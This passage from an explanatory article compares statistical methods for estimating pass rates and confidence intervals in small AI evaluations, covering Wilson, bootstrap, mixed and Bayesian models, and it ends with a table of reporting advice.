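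### The plain mean over tasks

The plain mean gives the ten tasks their 80% without any model, but its task-level interval, 54% to 106%, has an impossible upper limit.

A bootstrap keeps the limits between 0% and 100%. The analyst draws ten tasks at random from the ten, with replacement, recalculates the mean, and repeats this thousands of times. The draws have to be of whole tasks, because resampling the 50 attempts would treat them as independent. The middle 95% of the results runs from 50% to 100%. The upper limit is still suspect, because about 11% of the resamples contain neither failed task.

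Both methods break down on the 69 safe answers, where they give an interval from 100% to 100%.

The Wilson interval fixes this for a single pass rate. It contains every possible true rate p within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from p rather than from the observed rate. For a perfect score, the lower limit simplifies to n/(n + 3.84), which is 94.7% for 69 answers. Counting each of the ten tasks as one pass or failure gives an interval of 49% to 94%, but this works only because the answers within each task either all passed or all failed.

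| Method | 69 safe answers of 69 | Ten tasks, five attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| Single arcsine, random effects | 100% (98.6% to 100%) | 90.5% (56% to 100%) |
| Logistic regression, one shared rate | 100% (97.3% to 100%) | 80% (68% to 89%) |
| Binomial mixed model, averaged over the random effect | 100% (62% to 100%) | 80% (50% to 96%) |
| Beta-binomial | 100% (62% to 100%) | 80% (50% to 96%) |
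| Bayesian, one shared rate | 98.6% (94.9% to 99.96%) | 79% (67% to 89%) |
| Bayesian, clustered | 90% (61% to 99.8%) | 77% (51% to 95%) |
| Mean with standard error | 100% (100% to 100%) | 80% (54% to 106%) |
| Bootstrap | 100% (100% to 100%) | 80% (50% to 100%) |
| Wilson | 100% (94.7% to 100%) | 80% (49% to 94%), counting tasks |

The rows for logistic regression, the mixed model and the beta-binomial show likelihood-ratio intervals. For the ten tasks, the two methods that assume one shared rate give intervals that are much too narrow, because they treat the 50 attempts as independent.

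### Comparisons on real and simulated data

The choice of method usually matters less than it does in these two data sets. In *Empirical Comparisons of 12 Meta-analysis Methods for Synthesizing Proportions of Binary Outcomes* (2021), Lin, Xu and Chu applied 12 methods to data sets of proportions from the Cochrane Library, a collection of medical reviews. Some methods transformed the proportions before pooling them, while others, such as the mixed model, analysed the counts in one step. Lin, Xu and Chu found similar overall estimates in most data sets, but they suggest considering the one-step methods when event counts or samples are small, or when rates are very low or very high.

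The true rates in real data sets are unknown, so this comparison can show that methods agree but can't show that they are right. Nyaga and Arbyn report a similar agreement for 94 studies of incomplete surgery, where their logistic model gave 24.3% (20.8% to 28.8%) and an earlier analysis based on the normal approximation gave 23.1% (20.5% to 25.9%).

Lin and Xu had already recommended mixed and Bayesian models in 2020, on theoretical grounds and without a simulation of their own. They warn that the fitting algorithms may not converge with fewer than about ten studies or events, and the safety ratings have four data sets and no failures. They add that transformation methods will often produce an answer in such cases, but it may be badly biased. An error message from a mixed model can therefore be more useful than a precise-looking interval from an arcsine transform.

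Warton and Hui ran simulations modelled on an experiment in which snails of 64 lineages tried to drill into mussels. Each observation was a count out of 12, like an agent's passes in 12 attempts at a task. They compared two groups of 3, 6, 12 or 24 observations and simulated 1,000 data sets for each combination of settings. In some settings, the true rates also varied between observations, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on the logit scale.

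When the true rates did not vary within a group, all the tests had false-alarm rates near the intended 5%. When they varied, ordinary logistic regression gave too many false alarms at every sample size, because it ignored this variation and so underestimated the uncertainty. Adding a random effect largely solved this for groups of 12, with false-alarm rates of 5.1% to 7.3%, but the rate was as high as 11% for groups of three. An evaluator comparing two agents on three tasks each could therefore see about twice as many spurious differences as expected, even with the recommended random-effect model.

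Logistic methods also detected real differences more often than the single arcsine did, but much of that advantage came from their higher false-alarm rates in small samples. After Warton and Hui corrected for this, the mixed model's gain in power was usually 5% to 15%. They suggest resampling to control false alarms when observations are few. For rates near 0 or 1, they recommend likelihood-ratio tests because the tests that most software prints by default become too cautious there.

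These simulations test for a difference between two groups, so they are only indirect evidence about the accuracy of a pooled pass rate. They also cover the single arcsine transform, not the double.

*Is the ArcSine transformation so asinine in the end?*, the documentation of an R package for analysing proportions, replies that logistic regression has "very inflated type-I error rates" and that analysts should avoid it. Its stated reason is that the logit doesn't stabilise the variance, but logistic regression doesn't need constant variance because it uses the binomial variance directly. Warton and Hui's results support a narrower warning about small samples and leaving out the random effect.

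### Advice for AI evaluations

Bowyer and colleagues tested intervals on simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They drew 100 true accuracies and generated 200 data sets for each accuracy and size, or 80,000 in all. For independent questions, the Wilson and Bayesian intervals had close to the intended coverage at every size. The bootstrap did about as badly as the usual standard error, and the exact interval was wider than necessary. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals by default, since these take almost no effort to compute and are no worse in large samples.

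With clustered questions, only the Bayesian clustered model had the right coverage at all sizes. Even standard errors adjusted for clustering, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends, were too small when data were scarce. The test favoured the Bayesian model somewhat, because the simulation drew its true values from the same distributions the model used as priors. When Bowyer and colleagues tried mismatched priors, the Bayesian coverage was still generally at least as good as the standard method's. The prior can still dominate the result, as the four perfect data sets above show.

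Arawjo reached a similar conclusion from simulations that included samples from real benchmark results. Arawjo's software package, evalstats, uses the Wilson interval for a single pass rate on 15 to 100 items. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items. The package reports no statistics below 15 items, so it would give no interval for the ten tasks. That may be the most honest choice, but evaluators with twelve expensive tasks will still want to show how uncertain their result is. The package also has a version of the Wilson interval for repeated runs, but Arawjo leaves its validation to later work.

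Bowyer and colleagues recommend a paired Bayesian model for comparing AI models on the same questions, but Arawjo found that an adjusted interval by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage and ran much faster. The Bayesian method also got worse beyond about 125 items in Arawjo's tests.

NIST's guidance favours mixed models, at least for larger benchmarks. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, applied them to 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's summary, the estimates of accuracy on new questions were similar across methods, but the intervals were narrowest with the mixed model, wider when averaging several answers per question, and widest when averaging one answer per question. The mixed model's narrower intervals depend on assumptions about how question difficulty varies, which the evaluator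 can partly check against the data.

A mixed model can also show how two sets of problems with similar scores differ. The tested models averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic problems. On the table problems, they tended to succeed or fail consistently on each question, and the questions differed more in difficulty. Their answers to the same question varied more on the logic problems. Extra attempts at each question would therefore narrow the interval more for the logic problems, while the table problems would need more questions to narrow it.

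HiBayES, a 2025 framework from the UK AI Security Institute, uses Bayesian methods to fit the same kind of hierarchical model and is aimed partly at agent evaluations with little data. This approach is sensible for small evaluations because priors keep the estimates finite in cases where maximum-likelihood estimates would be infinite.

### Choosing a method and reporting it

Every report should include the raw counts, whatever the method, so that readers can redo any of these analyses. The unit of pooling is almost as important to report, because 40 passes in 50 attempts can come from 50 independent tasks or from ten tasks with five attempts each.

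| Pattern in the data | Method | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt on each of 15 or more independent tasks | Pass rate with a Wilson interval | Passes and attempts; task as the unit |
| Every attempt passed, or every attempt failed | Exact, Wilson or uniform-prior interval on the total | Counts per data set; number of different tasks; reasons for assuming one shared rate |
| Several attempts per task, for a claim about new tasks | Mean over tasks with a task-level standard error; a clustered Bayesian model if tasks are few | Passes and attempts per task; task as the unit; any prior; treatment of crashed attempts |
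| Several attempts per task, for a claim about these tasks only | Mean over tasks, with an interval based on within-task variance | Passes and attempts per task; a statement that the interval doesn't cover new tasks |
| Evaluation sets of unequal size and difficulty | Binomial mixed model, averaged over the random effect | Counts per set; set as the unit; τ; whether the figure is a mean or a median |
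| Rare harmful actions in sets of unequal size | Binomial mixed model; an exact interval on the total if one shared rate is plausible | Events and attempts per set; total events |
| Published pass rates from many studies, mostly far from 0% and 100% | Binomial mixed model, or the single arcsine if study weights are needed | Counts per study; study as the unit; mean or median; prediction interval |
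| Runs of equal size that differ only in seed | Mean over runs; the double arcsine gives nearly the same estimate | Counts per run; run as the unit; with the double arcsine, N and the scaling |
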